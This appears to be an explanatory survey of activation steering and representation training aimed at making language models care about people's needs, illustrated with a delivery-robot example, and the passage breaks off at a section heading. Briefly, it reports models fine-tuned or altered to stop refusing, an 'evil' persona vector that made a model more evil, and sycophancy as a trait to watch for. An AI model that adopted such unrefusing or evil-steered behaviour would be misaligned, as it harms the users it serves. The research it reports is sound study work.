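# Activation steering and representation training for making AI systems caring

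## How a model's traits can be changed from the inside

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering the numbers the model computes while it runs. Representation training instead alters the model's weights, the stored numbers that result from training, so that the model computes the changed numbers by itself. Researchers have used both methods since 2023, mostly to make models more honest or harder to misuse. A smaller, newer group of studies applies them to care, which here means a disposition to notice others' needs and take them into account when acting.

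Care in this sense goes beyond wording. A model can open with "I'm so sorry you're going through this" and then give advice that ignores everything the person wrote. A method that only makes replies sound kinder changes expressed empathy, the empathy that shows in the text, but may leave the model's conduct unchanged. To judge whether a method has changed expressed empathy or conduct, we need to know what it acts on.

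### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a large model released in 2020, has 96 layers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this process in terms that much of the later work on steering has adopted. The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Each layer reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total, which is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts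 this total into probabilities for the next token. Attention, one part of each layer, copies information from one token's stream into another's, so a "not" early in a sentence can affect what the model computes ten words later.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token, with hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Layers pass information on by addition, so a list of numbers that a researcher adds enters the calculation in the same form as the model's own contributions. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists until a later layer deletes it, so a single addition halfway through the model can affect every later layer.

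### Concepts as directions

A list of 1,600 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and the step from one point to another has a direction and a length. The linear representation hypothesis holds that many concepts correspond to directions in this space, and that how far a point lies along a direction reflects how strongly the concept is present. An early hint came from word embeddings in 2013, where the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

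The linear representation hypothesis comes in a weak form (some concepts are represented linearly) and a strong form (all are). The strong form is false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list several counterexamples, including language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form can't be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a concept that fails the test was not one of the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers drop the general question and make claims about one model, one layer, one concept and one set of test data at a time.

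One well-known set of word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Lee and colleagues also recount a case in which researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and tried to recover the board from its activations. A linear read-out that looked for white and black stones was right 62 to 75% of the time. Looking for "my stones" and "your stones" instead raised accuracy to 99%. The activations had contained the position all along, but organised by a different concept from the one the researchers first tried. Someone searching for care could easily meet the same problem if the model represents something related, such as whether a person needs help, rather than the concept as the researcher has worded it.

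Nobody has a settled explanation of why directions appear where they do. Frequency in the training text seems to matter, since models tend to represent common pairings, such as country and capital, linearly, but not rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the precise reason steering works is also unclear.

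### Reading, steering and training

Once researchers have a direction, they can use it in three ways. A toy model with two numbers per token is enough to show all three. Suppose its direction for care is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and its activation for some token is h = (3, 1).

A probe measures how strongly the trait is present by multiplying the lists h and v entry by entry and adding the results, which gives h · v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. This doesn't change the model, so probes suit monitoring.

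Steering adds the direction v, multiplied by a steering strength α, to the activation h while the model runs, so h becomes h + αv. With α = 2, the activation moves to (4.2, 2.6), and the probe now gives 4.6. The researcher usually repeats the addition for every token of the reply, and the model behaves as before once the additions stop.

Representation training changes the model's weights so that it produces the shifted activation with nothing added at run time. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, did this by training small add-on matrices to bring the model's activations close to a target, such as the original activation plus a steering vector. The training takes more work than steering, but afterwards each reply needs no extra computation.

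The toy model also shows how side effects arise. Suppose flattery has the direction u = (1, 0). Steering towards care raises the flattery reading from 3 to 4.2. In general, steering changes the reading along u by α(u · v), which is zero only if u and v are at right angles. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), two directions are rarely at exactly right angles, and a direction can also drift from one layer to the next.

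A direction that reads a trait well may not control it, for at least two reasons. First, the directions for different features can overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of a model whose directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap. A probe that detects only "cat" must not respond to "happy" at all, so it points somewhat away from the direction in which the model writes "cat". The best vector for reading a feature can therefore differ from the best vector for adding it. Second, an activation may contain information that no later layer uses. A probe shows that the information is present, but researchers have to intervene to learn whether it has any effect. Zou and colleagues proposed three ways to test this: strengthen or suppress the pattern, remove it and see what breaks, then put it back and see what recovers.

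A model's expressed empathy can be detected more reliably than it can be controlled. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, found directions for two kinds of expressed empathy in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Recognition means conveying an understanding of what someone is going through, and resonance means responding in tune with that person's feelings. Probes could detect both in every model. Adding the resonance direction to Qwen2.5-7B raised its score from an automatic empathy classifier by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2, about 26% of the difference between its ordinary replies to emotional prompts and its replies to neutral ones. The gain was 8% of the corresponding difference in Llama-3.1-8B and 4% in Gemma-2-9b. Increasing the steering strength does not solve this, because too much can severely degrade the text. At the highest setting for the recognition direction,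 Gemma's replies collapsed into repetition.

### Why not just tell the model to care?

Developers usually shape a model's behaviour through text. They can write instructions in the prompt or supply example replies, either in the prompt or for fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. They can also use rewards, where people or another model score the replies and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. All of these methods change the model's activations, since everything a model does passes through them. But the developer specifies the goal as instructions to follow, texts to imitate or outputs to prefer, and the prompt or the training determines what happens inside the model.

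Instructions take the least effort of these methods, and for many purposes they are enough. But somebody has to write the rules, and rules such as "ask how the person is before giving advice" and "mention a helpline if someone talks of suicide" suit the cases their author had in mind. A model can follow both to the letter and still give no weight to the needs of a user whose situation they don't cover. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, describes broad behavioural traits as abstract, dependent on context and hard to specify. A researcher who works with activations can use examples instead of a definition, collecting texts that show care and texts that lack it and taking the direction from the difference in activations. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors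 for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) argues that vectors can reproduce stylistic differences between bodies of text even when people find those differences hard to put into words, and that a single number sets the strength.

Fine-tuning on caring replies also teaches by example, so this argument is a stronger case against using rules than for working on activations. Steering's added benefits are mostly practical. It needs little data (Zou and colleagues typically found between 5 and 128 examples sufficient for a direction), and an operator can turn it up, down or off for each conversation.

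The trait may also already be in the model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, through the training of the open model OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. These early vectors still steered the finished assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training draws personas out more than it creates them. If that held for care, a developer would need to strengthen an existing trait, which sounds easier than creating one.

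That condition may not hold. The study covered four traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the cost of accuracy), rudeness and humour. The evil direction, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues call shallow and common online, matured quickly. Humour, which takes more skill with language, had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Care as defined above seems closer to humour, because the model has to work out what somebody needs before it can give that need weight.

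A steering vector computed from the difference between two sets of texts includes everything that separates them. If the caring replies happen to be longer and more apologetic, the vector will also capture length and apology. Early enthusiasm for steering has generally cooled. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect of steering varies substantially with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the data and the layer. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell their models over the internet generally do not give to outsiders.

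### Origins

Researchers had steered image generators by vector arithmetic for years, for example by adding a "smile" to a face. In 2022, a group led by Nishant Subramani found steering vectors for language models, but each vector required its own numerical search. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that a steering vector could be computed from two short prompts. The team ran GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1,600 numbers per activation, on the word "Love" and recorded its activations at one layer. They did the same for "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added the result to the residual stream near the start of a new prompt.

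Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the steering vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

When Turner and colleagues added the activations for "Love" without subtracting those for "Hate", the model went on insulting the reader. A plausible reason is that the activations for "Love" also encode much that has nothing to do with love, such as the word's position at the start of a text, and that subtracting "Hate" cancels what the two words share. They also tested whether steering merely amounts to inserting a word into the prompt, using a vector made from "Anger" minus "Calm". Adding the difference between the two words' embeddings at layer 20 made the text hardly any angrier. Adding the difference between their activations at layer 20 made it much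 angrier, so most of the effect came from processing in the layers between the embedding and layer 20.

Striking single examples are weak evidence, and the researchers had chosen many of theirs as the best of three. Their larger tests showed more modest results. When they asked Llama-3-8B to continue negative film reviews positively, steering with "Love" minus "Hate" raised the success rate from 42% to 67%, but their measure of clumsy text more than doubled. The test also measured only whether the wording was positive, which is far from measuring care.

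Later in 2023 Zou and colleagues named the wider field representation engineering. They combined methods for reading a model's internal representations with methods for controlling them, and applied both to honesty, emotion, power-seeking and harmlessness, among other topics. In their best-known result, their methods raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

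Most later work aimed at honesty, refusal and harmful traits. Wehner and colleagues counted 64 papers that tried to steer such broad behavioural traits and only eight that tried to steer values, goals or ethical principles. Work on care is recent and mostly uses small open models, as Jisun did in August 2026. A month later, *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) examined whether empathy has one direction or several.

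## Choosing what kind of care to aim at

A researcher has to decide what kind of care a direction should represent before looking for it. "Care" covers several things that usually occur together in people but can occur separately in a model.

Suppose a language model controls a delivery robot that must reach an address within twenty minutes. On the way, the robot passes an old man sitting on the kerb, who says he can't remember where he lives. Care could mean several things here. The model could notice that the man needs help, meaning that its activations represent his need. It could express empathy in its reply to him. It could stop, call someone and wait, even though it will then miss its deadline. Care also varies in scope, which is the range of beings whose needs the model takes into account. A robot that stops for the customer who ordered the parcel might not stop for a stranger or an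 injured dog.

A robot can easily do some of these without the others. One that tells the man how frightening this must be and then drives on has worded its reply well but done nothing to help him. One that says only "Stay here, I have called an ambulance" and waits has helped him without expressing any sympathy. A robot may also notice the man's distress and neither comfort nor help him. A probe could give a high reading for his distress even if the robot never slowed down.

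Each kind of care needs its own test. A probe can measure whether a model detects that someone is in need. Researchers assess wording with human raters or a scheme such as EPITOME, which scores the empathy in written replies. Testing for sacrifice requires tasks in which helping uses up something the model could have kept, as in the Empathy-in-Action tests and allocation games. Researchers test the scope of care by varying who is in need, including animals.

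A model can't deliberately help someone whose need it hasn't noticed, so noticing need is the natural place to start. Two studies of moral concepts inside models are relevant here.

### Whether models register harm

Both studies rely on moral foundations theory, which holds that human moral judgment draws on several partly distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. The theory predicts that these concerns fall into two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into communities.

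Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five of these concerns in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the other seven were the same models after further training as assistants. The researchers collected about 200 one-sentence scenes for each concern, and about 200 more of behaviour that was merely unconventional. In one care scene, a girl smirks when a stranger drops a phone on a train. To get the direction for care, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the unconventional scenes from the average for the care scenes.

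They then tried the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven base models, posts about care lay further along the care direction than posts without moral content, and the same held for the other four concerns. So models acquire these directions by learning to predict text, before anyone trains them to be helpful. The separation is modest, though. In the weakest cases, even at the layer that separates them best, the moral post lay further along the direction in only a little more than 55% of pairs of one moral and one non-moral post. Training the models as assistants had no consistent effect, improving the separation along the care direction in Llama-3.1-8B and reducing it in Qwen2.5-7B.

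Yu and colleagues also split the care direction into narrower parts using sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. They report separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress in the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B. This distinction would matter to anyone choosing a target, because the man on the kerb is distressed but not injured. However, the evidence for it is weak, because the feature they cite for emotional distress appears under authority in their own list, with a label about organisational management.

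Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, tested three base models from the OLMo family using more closely matched sentences. The study paired each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic, and trained a probe for each moral concern on 32 pairs. In the smallest model, the care probe distinguished new moral sentences from their neutral counterparts without error at 13 of 16 layers. The test used only 16 sentences, so the result shows that harm is easy to detect in such text but does not give a precise accuracy.

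The angles between the six probes are more informative. For two directions of length 1, the product u · v from the toy model is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Across the layers of the smallest model, the average cosine between the probes for two moral concerns ranged from about 0.22 to 0.27. At a typical middle layer it was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson built probes in the same way for six non-moral concepts, including sentiment, tense and topic, and their average cosine was only 0.013.

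Care therefore has its own direction in these models, but it shares a component with every other moral concern. As with flattery in the toy model, this overlap causes side effects. Pushing by 10 along the care direction would raise the reading for another concern by about 2.6 on average. At that middle layer, the overlap with care ranged from 0.19 for authority to 0.26 for fairness.

Nobody yet knows whether the shared component is moral or just emotional. Sentences about cruelty or betrayal are more emotionally charged than their neutral counterparts, and a direction for emotional charge would show up in all six probes. Repeating the procedure with emotional but non-moral sentences would settle the question. Reblitz-Richardson describes this experiment but did not run it. If the shared component is emotional, a vector meant to represent care may partly represent emotional charge.

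The two studies also disagree about whether care is close to sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson used an algorithm to group the six directions by similarity, and it put care with sanctity at 10 of the 16 layers, possibly because both concern protecting something vulnerable, whether people or sacred things. Yu and colleagues instead found that care and sanctity each stood somewhat apart, while fairness, loyalty and authority clustered together. Neither study found the grouping that moral foundations theory predicts, though the August test had too few possible groupings to rule it out.

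The results may differ only because the models and measures differ. The pairing may also be partly an artefact. A grouping algorithm has to assign every concern to a group, so if the other concerns are close together, two outliers can land in the same group without being close to each other. Anyone steering a model towards care should probably check whether it starts to talk more about purity and disgust, but there is no firm reason to expect it.

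A side experiment by Reblitz-Richardson gives more reason to doubt that there is a single care direction. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions in a 7-billion-parameter model from 30 scenes that psychologists had written and tested, five for each concern. The care direction from these scenes had a cosine of only 0.19 with the one from the original sentences. At a nearby layer, directions for different concerns, computed by the same method from the original sentences, had an average cosine of 0.41. Noise must explain part of the gap, since five scenes are very few, but the choice of texts still seems to have mattered more than the choice of concern. Care was also the least stable of the six directions in the smallest model when Reblitz-Richardson redrew the training sentences at random.

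### From harm in a sentence to need in a task

It is unclear how far these results carry over to the robot. They show that models register harm in short texts that are about little else. The robot's model would receive the old man's words along with map data, instructions and a running clock, and neither study tested anything like that.

The scenes are also a poor match. Those that Yu and colleagues used for care show someone mocking, insulting or excluding another person, but nobody has wronged the man on the kerb. A direction built from such scenes may respond more to cruelty than to need. A researcher who wants a model to notice need would do better to start from scenes in which people need help and no one is to blame.

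The robot also faces a conflict between a person's need and an order, and models seem to represent conflicts differently from single concerns. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The directions for the two concerns in conflict accounted for only about 12% of the matching dilemma direction, compared with about 4% for two unrelated concerns. Some of the remainder comes from style, since the dilemmas read like stories and the single-concern sentences like statements. Even so, a vector computed from simple sentences about harm may miss much of what the model computes when helping someone conflicts with another concern.

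### What steering these directions changed

Yu and colleagues then added the directions to the activations while the models answered a standard questionnaire about moral concerns. They intervened at the last token of each question and computed the expected rating from the probabilities that the model gave to the answers 1 to 5. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the score for that concern rose when they added its direction and fell when they subtracted it, roughly in proportion to the steering strength.

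The standard for that count was lenient, because the researchers searched every layer and needed only one that responded well. One of the two failures was care itself, in the assistant version of Qwen3-30B. In the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B, care responded most strongly of the five concerns and authority least. The shifts were small. The reported slope for that Llama model is 1.42, so the strongest push, a fifth of an activation's usual length, moves an answer by about 0.3 on the five-point scale. Pushes of that size did little damage to general knowledge, with accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test falling by at most 2.25 percentage points across the 11 models checked.

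In a further test, the researchers used a vector running from authority to care and gave the models a different questionnaire, about personal values. The vector was expected to raise values such as benevolence and lower values such as conformity. It did so in 76% of cases, compared with about half by chance. Answers to a single question about political views moved in the expected direction in only 4 of 14 models.

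These results all concern answers to questionnaires. The models never wrote a sentence in the steering tests, so the results don't show how steering affects what they write, much less whether they would help someone when that meant giving something up. A robot whose model rates compassion 4.3 instead of 4.0 could still drive past the old man. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not comprehensively measure side effects that would matter in deployment, such as changes in refusals, bias or toxicity.

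Reblitz-Richardson examined generated text only in a preliminary check. Removing a concern's direction changed how the 7-billion-parameter model continued texts about that concern, and adding the direction changed the continuations more at higher strengths. The check had no comparison with random directions, so any strong change to the activations might have had a similar effect. The largest effects came at strengths that take activations outside their normal range.

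### Boundless care

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious target in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, which is to build AI systems around four ideas from Buddhist thought. Mindfulness means that a system monitors its own processes, emptiness means that it treats its goals and beliefs as provisional, and non-duality means that it draws no deep line between itself and others. The fourth idea, boundless care, is an unconditional concern for the flourishing of all beings, without favourites, and this scope is its most distinctive demand. They describe boundless care as an orientation towards reducing suffering and explicitly not as a feeling, which separates it from expressed empathy.

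Laukkonen and colleagues warn of two ways to get this wrong. "Cold wisdom" is understanding how beings depend on one another without using that understanding to help. A robot that registers the man's distress and drives on would be close to this. "Dumb compassion" is eagerness to help without understanding what causes the distress. A robot might take the man to the first address he mentions, a house he left thirty years ago.

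They also give a case much like the robot's, in which a climber is so set on reaching the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured climber and tells himself it was necessary. They think the remedy is attention, and that he wouldn't dismiss the suffering in front of him so easily if he were fully present to it. This seems only half right. The climber has seen the injured man, since he steps over him and has an excuse ready, but he doesn't give the man's need enough weight against reaching the summit.

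Their mathematics has the same gap. They work within active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent acts to reduce the mismatch between what it predicts and what it observes. Their formula for boundless care includes the term p(o | s, w, γ), the probability of an observation o given the AI's own state s, the well-being of others w, and a factor γ that sets how much the AI trusts evidence about others' well-being. They would set γ high for signs of distress.

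A high γ lets the AI notice clearly who is suffering. Whether it then tries to relieve the suffering depends on which states it expects or prefers, and other terms in the formula have to specify those. Laukkonen and colleagues say the AI should treat others' suffering as an error of its own to correct, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee this.

Boundless care also doesn't settle what the robot should do, because the person waiting for the parcel counts too, and the parcel might contain insulin. A model that considers everyone's needs still has to weigh them against each other. The proposal reflects this difficulty in general terms, since it includes a requirement that the system be able to judge when some suffering serves a longer-term good, as in raising a child.

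Laukkonen and colleagues ran a pilot that was much narrower than their proposal. They used structured prompts to have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reflect on the principles. They report that this improved its performance on AILuminate, a benchmark of requests designed to draw out dangerous or undesirable behaviour, particularly when a prompt combined the principles. The pilot changed only the prompts, without directly modifying the model's activations or weights. AILuminate measures whether a model declines to do harm, so a model could score perfectly without ever acting to help anyone.

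### Measuring the baseline first

A model may already have the trait a researcher plans to add. Steering can then improve the model's behaviour only slightly and could make it much worse, so it helps to measure its ordinary behaviour first.

The most extensive evidence for this comes from Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, an audit of 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each trait they computed a persona vector from the model's own replies, added it at several layers with steering strengths up to 2.5, and had a language model score every steered reply for the trait from 0 to 100. They then sorted the traits into three classes:

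| Class | Score without steering | Average gain at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Natural: the model shows the trait by default | 70 or more | 10 points or less |
| Steerable: steering brings the trait out | below 70 | 10 points or more |
| Intractable: the trait resists the method | below 70 | 10 points or less, or no usable vector |

Seventeen of the traits describe good or bad ways a clinician might treat a patient. Empathy was natural in both models, as were recognising strain in the relationship, staying calm in the face of strong emotion, owning up to mistakes, admitting uncertainty and being trustworthy. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the 17 traits as desirable, including these six, and the other ten as undesirable. None of those ten was natural in either model. In a separate set of traits for teaching children, both models were also patient, gentle and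 respectful by default.

Steering towards empathy was therefore close to pointless in these models. In gpt-oss-20b, the empathy score fell by about 8 points on average, and the score for staying calm when faced with strong emotion fell by about 15. The audit didn't compare these results with steering along random vectors, so part of the fall may be a general effect of strong steering on text.

Steering changed other traits that resemble care a lot. It raised excessive validation by 35 points in gpt-oss-20b and enmeshment by 37 points in Qwen3-8B. Excessive validation means affirming a person's feelings and choices to the point of avoiding any challenge, and enmeshment means the clinician takes over the patient's perspective as their own. Someone trying to make an already empathetic model warmer could easily increase one of these traits instead, because they have more room to increase.

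A model can have a direction for a trait even when attempts to steer toward it fail. Zeng and colleagues could not compute a vector for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples. They instead computed the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned not to refuse such requests. Adding it to the original model raised the evil score to 62 out of 100. When steering toward a trait fails, it's worth checking whether the examples were inadequate before concluding that the model lacks the trait.

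Finding the baseline takes much less computing than the full set of steered runs, which took between 3 and 13 hours per trait on a single high-end chip. Zeng and colleagues suggest generating unsteered replies to 20 to 40 prompts first, and skipping the steered runs if the average score is 70 or more. This shortcut gave the same label as the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. A researcher using it would have skipped only one trait that steering could raise.

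The scores deserve some caution. The language model gpt-oss-20b scored all the replies, including its own in half of the audit, although the researchers compared its scores with an OpenAI model's on three traits and found a similar pattern. A single psychologist judged what is desirable. The audit defines empathy as reflecting a user's emotional experience with warmth, validation and curiosity, which is mostly a matter of wording.

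That last point matters most for the delivery robot. Both models were also goal-oriented by default, which the audit defines partly as resisting distraction. A model with both traits would presumably speak kindly to the old man and also treat him as a distraction, and the two scores don't show which trait would have more effect on what it does. Zeng and colleagues scored the agent traits from written answers to questions such as "How would you proceed?". A baseline for helping when it sets back the model's task would need runs in which the model has a deadline and can miss it.

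## Preparing the data and finding a direction for care

Once a researcher knows that a model falls short, most of the remaining work is choosing two groups of texts. To find a direction, the researcher averages the model's activations over each group and subtracts one average from the other. This calculation gives a result for any two groups, so the choice of texts determines whether the direction represents care, politeness or long sentences.

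### From a description to a vector

Suppose a researcher wants the delivery robot's model to give more weight to the people it meets. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Write a description of the trait, such as "notices when someone needs help and acts on it, even if the task suffers".
2. Build a contrast set, which here consists of instructions that bring the trait out, opposite instructions that hold it back, and a list of situations where the difference would show.
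3. Have the model reply to each situation under both kinds of instruction, or collect replies that people have already written.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, score the replies, and discard those that don't show what they should.
5. Run the remaining replies through the model and record its activations at one layer, either averaged over the tokens of a reply or taken from the last token alone.
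6. Average the activations of the caring replies, do the same for the uncaring ones, and subtract the second average from the first.

With h(x) for the recorded activation of reply x, N₊ caring replies x₊ and N₋ uncaring replies x₋, the steering vector is

v = (1/N₊) Σ h(x₊) − (1/N₋) Σ h(x₋)

The difference of means is the average activation for caring replies minus the average for uncaring ones. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, suppose the caring replies give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and the uncaring replies give (1, 2) and (1, 4). The caring average is (4, 2) and the uncaring average is (1, 3), so the vector is (3, −1). To use this vector as a probe, we take its dot product with each activation, which gives 8 and 12 for the caring replies and 1 and −1 for the uncaring ones. A cut-off of 5 would sort all four correctly.

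The subtraction removes whatever the two groups share and leaves only their differences, including any we don't want. If all four replies mentioned parcels, and this raised each reply's second number by 10, both averages would rise by the same amount and the vector would still be (3, −1).

### The persona-vector pipeline

Runjin Chen and colleagues developed persona vectors in 2025 for finished assistants, which follow instructions such as "be evil". Moskvoretskii and colleagues needed a version for base models, which only continue text. They described a character called Alex in the third person, once with a trait and once with its opposite. They then gave the model the start of a sentence to finish, such as one in which Alex finds his neighbour's wallet full of cash.

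For each trait, the researchers wrote five pairs of descriptions and combined them with 20 situations, which gave 100 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100, separately for the trait and for coherence, and they kept only those that scored above 50 on both. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each continuation, took the difference of means, and tested the resulting vector on 20 new situations.

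The choice of judge had little effect on the vectors. When the researchers replaced the judge with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the new vector for each trait had a cosine of at least 0.93 with the old one. The format of the text had a much larger effect. For the trait "evil", they also computed vectors from dialogues and from short stories, and the cosines between the vectors from the three formats were all below 0.5.

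All three vectors still made the model more evil, but in different ways. The vector from character descriptions led to more lashing out at people after a challenge, and the one from dialogues led to more harm in the name of a moral ideal. The type of data might also affect a direction for care, with dialogues producing one for comforting people and stories producing one for doing things for them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

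With character descriptions, 72% of the generated pairs passed the filter, compared with 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues. Dialogues are the closest format to what an assistant does, but a researcher would need to generate about five times as many pairs with them as with character descriptions to get the same number through the filter.

The uncaring examples in a contrast set may be harder to write than the caring ones. Leading models routinely refused to write the malicious stories, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues drafted them with a version of Llama altered to stop it refusing. If a model won't write a callous reply to the old man on the kerb, the researcher has no uncaring example to subtract from the caring one.

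### Vectors from stories about emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used a method without an opposite group to study the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, including "compassionate", "empathetic", "kind" and "loving", and 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbour's dog that keeps escaping. For each pair of emotion and topic, the model wrote 12 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion, giving 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all.

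The instructions forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the feeling through actions, body language and dialogue. The researchers averaged the activations over each story starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions.

Subtracting that average should remove most of the kind of emotional charge that Reblitz-Richardson could not rule out in the moral directions, because the stories for all 171 emotions contain it. It is less likely to remove pleasantness, because only some of the emotions are pleasant. The vectors varied most along an axis from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which accounted for 26% of the variation. A "loving" vector therefore probably includes some cheerfulness, which the man on the kerb doesn't need.

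The last step removes patterns that have nothing to do with emotion. The researchers had the model write emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions in which its activations varied most, keeping enough of them to account for half of the variation. They then projected these directions out of each emotion vector, which means removing the part of the vector that lies along them. In the toy model, suppose that neutral text varies mainly in the second number, along n = (0, 1). The vector v = (3, −1) has v · n = −1, so projecting n out gives (3, −1) + (0, 1) = (3, 0). Sofroniew and colleagues report that this step reduced noise in the readings but that their qualitative findings held without it.

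They also found that the direction depends on whose words the activations come from. In a second dataset, the model wrote dialogues between a person and an assistant, each assigned an emotion separately. The direction for the speaker's emotion was nearly at right angles to the direction for the other party's emotion. Care needs both a direction for distress and one for a warm response, so recording activations only while a distressed user is talking may miss the second, and recording them only during the reply may miss the first.

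### What each method needs

Two further studies come closer to care itself, and later sections cover their results. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* computed directions from support-forum messages that people had labelled for empathy. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, used generated texts in which helping someone conflicts with a task. Joschka Braun, in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used ready-made multiple-choice questions on how an assistant should behave. The table lists these methods with those described above and the two-word method of Turner and colleagues.

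| Method | Examples | Activations taken from | Judge | Source of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words (Turner and colleagues) | 2 prompts | the words themselves | none | the choice of words |
| Labelled answers (Braun) | 250 pairs per behaviour | usually the answer token | none | the answer key |
| Persona vectors (Moskvoretskii and colleagues) | 100 prompts per trait | average over the continuation | a language model | descriptions and a scoring rubric |
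| Emotion vectors (Sofroniew and colleagues) | 1,200 stories per emotion | average from the 50th token | people read a small sample | one word, as the model understands it |
| Forum messages (*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*) | 100 high and 100 low per kind of empathy | last token | human labels | a labelling scheme |
| Task conflicts (Cadile) | 35 pairs, plus 15 for testing | average over the text | none | two instructions and five scenarios |

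Every method in the table needs access to activations, but getting enough examples is rarely a problem. Braun found that for most of the 36 behaviours tested, vectors from about 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors from 500 pairs. When the prompts included explicit instructions and the model had not yet answered, 10 pairs were enough for most behaviours. A stable vector may still represent something other than the intended behaviour.

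### Where the definition of care comes in

A researcher who uses examples instead of rules still has to define care. Each entry in the last column of the table is a choice about what counts as care, though less visible than it would be in a rule.

The uncaring replies define the trait as much as the caring replies do. In the toy model, subtracting the uncaring average (1, 3) from the caring average (4, 2) gave (3, −1). Suppose those uncaring replies were rude, and the researcher replaces them with polite replies that stick to the task and average (4, 0). The same caring replies then give the vector (0, 2). The cosine between the two vectors is about −0.32, so using the first vector to steer the model away from rudeness would also push it slightly towards ignoring people for the sake of the task.

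Published contrast sets differ in what they treat as the opposite of care. Cadile's caring instruction asks the model to put human wellbeing first, and the opposite instruction asks it to put task efficiency first. Moskvoretskii and colleagues weren't looking for care, but their data includes it as the opposite of two other traits. The opposite of the evil Alex is a natural helper with a strong ethical compass, and the opposite of the rude Alex is warm, patient and attentive to feelings. Presumably, subtracting the evil vector would push the model towards good conduct, and subtracting the rudeness vector would push it towards good manners. Their sycophantic Alex also speaks warmly, so a researcher who describes care mainly as warmth could get a vector that contains some flattery.

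Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a single word and had it write the stories. The word's meaning in those stories therefore depends on the model's training text, and can be narrower than the word suggests. They published five randomly chosen stories for "loving". In one, a man mends a fence but leaves a board loose so that a dog can keep visiting him. The others are about a partner, a child, a mentor and close friends. All five characters love someone they already know, so a direction built from such stories may represent attachment, which wouldn't lead a model to help a stranger.

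The rubric also reflects values. The audit by Zeng and colleagues defines empathy mostly by wording, so a judge using that definition would give "Stay here, I have called an ambulance" a low score, and the filter would discard the reply that helped the man most. A judge told to look for replies that put helping ahead of the task would keep it.

### What makes a direction poor

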